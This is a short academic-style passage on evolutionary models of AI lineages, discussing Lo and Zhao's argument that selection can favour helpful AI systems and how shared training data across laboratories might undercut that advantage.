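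Current theories of AI evolution usually assume definite lines of descent. In Harris's model, AI systems form a tree in which each program has one designer. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, assume lineages that pass on their behavior and compete for resources. They conclude that selection can favor AI systems that help people, if people respond by restoring the helpful lineages after failures. This requires the benefit to reach the helpful system's own descendants. If every laboratory trains on the same pool of data, a helpful model's text may improve its rivals' successors as much as its own developer's, which would remove the advantage.
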